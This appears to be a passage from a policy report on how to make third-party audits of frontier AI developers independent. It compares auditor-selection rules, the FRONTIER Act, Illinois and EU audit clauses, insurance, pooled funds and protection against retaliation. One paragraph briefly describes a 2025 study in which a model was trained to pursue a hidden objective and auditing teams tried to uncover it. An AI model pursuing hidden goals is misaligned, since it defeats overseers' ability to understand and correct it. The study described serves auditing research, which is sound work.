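A stored copy of a model suits repeat measurement better than a factory chimney does, because the copy doesn't change between visits. If the developer keeps the exact version and the auditor keeps its test questions and settings, a second team can rerun the tests and see whether the results fall within the expected range. It can also recount the gaps in a monitoring log. But a conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low" isn't a measurement that the team can repeat. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models depended heavily on the method of analysis, so two honest teams could easily disagree.

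The accuracy bonus would be the riskiest part to copy, because it would reward an auditor for agreeing with the second team even when the auditor had found a real problem that the second team missed. A regulator could avoid this by planting a known fault and checking whether the auditor reports it, an idea that Duflo and colleagues trace to theoretical work on contracts. Anthropic's researchers did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. Such a test measures an auditor's skill better than its independence, because an auditor that knows it is being tested has no reason to be lenient.

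### Questions that need legal powers

An outsider can check what the parties publish for contradictions. The questions below mostly concern private conversations, unpublished records and things that might have happened, so answering them requires other methods.

| Question | Power that would help | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer link the next contract or future access to a mild report? | Demand both parties' contracts and correspondence, and interview the negotiators | A spoken hint that both sides deny |
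| Did the auditor weaken a finding after the developer read the draft? | Demand every draft and the developer's comments | Criticism the auditor never wrote down |
| Did the developer show the auditor only its best tests or training runs? | Demand the full list, then repeat the audit on a sample the regulator chose | Records the developer never made |
| Did anyone on the team own shares or discuss a job? | Demand brokerage statements and recruitment records | A private hope of being hired |
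| Would a different team have reached the same result? | Repeat the audit | Mistakes both teams would make |
| Would the developer have replaced a harsher auditor? | Assign the auditor for a fixed term | Pressure through the auditor's other business |

Demanding records from both the developer and the auditor is a much stronger check than demanding them from one, because an email missing from the developer's files may still be in the auditor's. This works only if the records still exist, so a law needs to specify how long both must keep their drafts and messages. Arthur Andersen's staff, for example, shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached.

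Interviews are most useful when lying to the interviewer is an offence and a confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering. For instance, OpenAI and Tomek Korbak disagree about why the company dismissed him, and there is no public record of the conversation he describes. An investigator who could question the managers and read the personnel file would be much more likely to find out whether his contact with METR was the reason.

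Assigning the auditor removes the developer's most obvious way to apply pressure in future and would make some of the other investigations less necessary, but it does not uncover past pressure.

### Inspecting the audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the US, inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. It reads firms' working papers for selected audits, can require their staff to testify, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. A similar board for AI auditors would raise many claims of independence from "declared" to "inspected" without a government having to test any models.

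But the company under audit still chooses and pays the auditor, and inspectors keep finding bad work. In about 46% of the audits the board reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The figure still shows that two decades of inspection have not made auditors reliable.

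Inspectors also need to be independent of the firms they inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked information about which audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. The leaks came from people at the board, including some whom KPMG later hired. A similar board for AI audits would recruit from an even smaller pool. If it repeated an audit to check the result, the repeat would mean little if the auditor had known in advance which audit would be chosen.

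### Accreditation under international standards

An accreditation body checks whether an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify something. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, has a category for fully independent bodies, which may not design, supply or use the items they inspect. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI. Customers could look up an accredited AI auditor in a public register, and the auditor would have to show its conflict-of-interest procedures to the accreditation body's visiting assessors.

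Koivula and Tlaie want formal accreditation of AI assessors and admire Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, machinery and much else. But a respected name and established procedures did not prevent a subsidiary of one of them, TÜV SÜD, from wrongly declaring a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil stable in 2018. The dam collapsed the following January, killing 270 people.

The Gujarat trial is even more direct evidence against relying on certificates, because all the auditors in it were certified. Accreditation mainly shows that an organisation has suitable people and procedures, and is weaker evidence of what happened in a particular engagement. The technical standards are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors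 want to measure. Accreditors could check that an AI auditor followed its chosen method but would struggle to judge whether the method was good.

### Licensed verifiers chosen by developers

Several American proposals would have governments license private "independent verification organisations" and let developers choose among them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster. Fathom has drafted model legislation based on the idea, so it has a stake in the debate.

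The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bind developers by law, unlike the White House accord. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit it first.

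The bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, many of the powers in the table above. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials, order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings, and rule on whether a redaction was too broad. The developer and the verifier would have to keep their records for five years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model. The bill exempts assessment reports sent to the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists would not gain the same access.

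Developers would still choose the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers who depend on developers for business have a financial reason to set lower standards. Evidence from Gujarat strongly supports this. Auditors there competed for clients who wanted a cheap, favourable report, despite the threat of losing their certificates.

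Supporters could answer that a lenient verifier would risk more under the bill than a lenient auditor did in Gujarat. It could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Verifiers might also care more about their reputations in a field with only a few prominent firms. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience shows it is not enough without regulatory oversight. The threat of losing a licence is also slow to take effect, because a false assurance may do no visible harm for years.

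The power to order another assessment is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. It would be much more useful if the Under Secretary chose a different verifier, which the bill does not clearly guarantee. The verifier would mainly judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A second team could rerun the tests behind that judgement, but a different answer would not prove that the original verifier had been biased.

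### The independence clauses in current laws and bills

The FRONTIER Act also includes a simpler yearly audit of whether developers followed their own published safety frameworks. It covers a larger group of developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Illinois has already enacted a very similar requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

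Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of the same shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk towards making them show that their processes work.

| | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Illinois law | EU Digital Services Act |
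|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Platform |
| Financial ties | Neither may have a financial interest in the other | Regulations would set the rules | Neither may have a financial interest in the other | No conflicts of interest with the platform or connected companies |
| Payment that depends on results | Banned | Regulations would set the rules | Banned | Banned |
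| Who can see the unredacted report | Under Secretary, though the drafting is unclear | Under Secretary and Attorney General | No state body has an explicit right | European Commission and the national regulator |
| Status | Bill | Bill | Law, with audits from January 2028 | In force |

A ban on "financial interest" would cover shares but, read narrowly, might not cover free computing, gifts from the developer's employees or a large consulting contract. The federal bill comes closer to addressing these gaps. It would require licensed verifiers to report their funding sources and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. But it leaves the details to regulations, so it is not yet clear whether Transluce's gifts from Anthropic employees would be acceptable. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to report every year on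 how independent the verifiers are.

The Illinois law is weakest on access. DLA Piper (2026) points out that it gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted report, although developers must keep one for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. The state would therefore often have to trust the developer's description of what it removed, as the public does. The federal bill is inconsistent about access to its yearly audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

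The European rules are more specific about an auditor's other business with the platform. An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. A rule like this would stop Goodfire from helping OpenAI to debug a training run and then auditing the result a month later. An auditor may also serve the same platform for no more than ten consecutive years. Platforms must give auditors access to data and premises and must not unduly influence their work. The European Commission can demand records, inspect premises and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore check an auditor's claims, but the platform still selects and pays the auditor, and nobody licenses auditors.

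The federal bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

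If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audits might never begin. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, and names the Illinois law as one of its targets. This provision would have less effect on the laws in California and New York, which, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

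Other states have considered licensed verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI reports that California's bill failed this session, Virginia is studying the idea, and Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved organisations. Certification in Connecticut would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Developers therefore have another reason to want a favourable verdict, so outsiders should look closely at who picks the verifier.

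### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to send in demanding assessors. If the law made insurers publish their premiums, outsiders could also learn from them, because a developer would struggle to explain away a sharp rise after an inspection.

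Insurance and inspection have developed together before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. Boiler explosions were frequent and local enough for insurers to price the risk. AI catastrophes would be rare and possibly global, which Koivula and Tlaie concede makes the approach difficult.

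Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the largest accidents. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer loses the same amount as it would in an accident costing $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $49 billion of damage. Insurance could make assessors stricter about common, moderate harms, but it is least useful for the disasters that frontier audits are meant to prevent. It also needs clear liability law, since an insurer has little to lose if nobody can successfully sue its client.

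### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a fund, paid for by developers, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

This would copy two of the four changes made in Gujarat by having someone other than the audited company assign auditors and by paying them centrally. The fund could also add repeat audits if its contracts with developers allowed them. It could start without waiting for a legislature to act, which is an advantage given the state of the federal bill.

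A voluntary fund could not stop a developer that dislikes the results from ending its contributions, refusing the fund's assessors or arguing for a friendlier board. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founders and provide the first money, so companies under assessment would help design the institution. A legal duty to contribute and to admit the chosen assessors would solve most of these problems. Anthropic's proposal on government funding for embedded evaluators, due by 15 December, may show how much of that duty a leading developer would accept.

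### Direct government testing

A government could also do the testing itself. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. These powers go well beyond the voluntary Code of Practice. The UK AI Security Institute had no such powers when Anthropic declined to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

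Government testers don't depend on the developer for money or contracts, but the government has interests of its own. It may want its companies to beat foreign rivals, may use the developer's models in its armed forces, or may be in a political dispute with the developer. These interests could lead it to test one company too leniently and another too harshly, and it can often classify the evidence. The best remedy is to make the government publish its methods and as much of its evidence as possible, and let another body repeat the tests.

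A body with legal powers may still lack the staff to use them. The FAA had full legal authority over Boeing but relied on Boeing's employees. Similarly, a testing institute that cannot match developers' salaries may end up relying on the developers' own measurements.

### Protecting auditors from retaliation

A developer can punish an auditor by suing it, ending its contract, cutting off its access or not inviting it back. It can also discipline an employee who helped the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and for sanctions against companies that retaliate.

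The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers in some ways. Developers that withheld access would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a verifier could refer violations to the Attorney General. The bill would also make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury.

That immunity addresses a reasonable fear, because no small non-profit could survive being sued over a disaster. But it also protects careless verifiers, which weakens the incentive to be careful that compulsory insurance would create. An auditor that publishes bad news has more reason to expect the developer to sue it for breach of confidentiality, and the immunity does not mention such claims. The bill's section on verifiers also does not stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a critical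 report.

The developer's own staff may need protection even more, because they have more to lose by talking. The bill's predecessor included a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. Illinois strengthened employees' channels for reporting concerns internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but those channels would not necessarily protect an engineer who spoke to an outside auditor.

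American accounting rules include an inexpensive safeguard against companies quietly dismissing their auditors. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any important disagreements from roughly the previous two years. The departing auditor must then state in a letter, which the company files publicly, whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could still dismiss a critical auditor, but it would have to explain the dismissal publicly, and the auditor would have a legal right to contradict the explanation.
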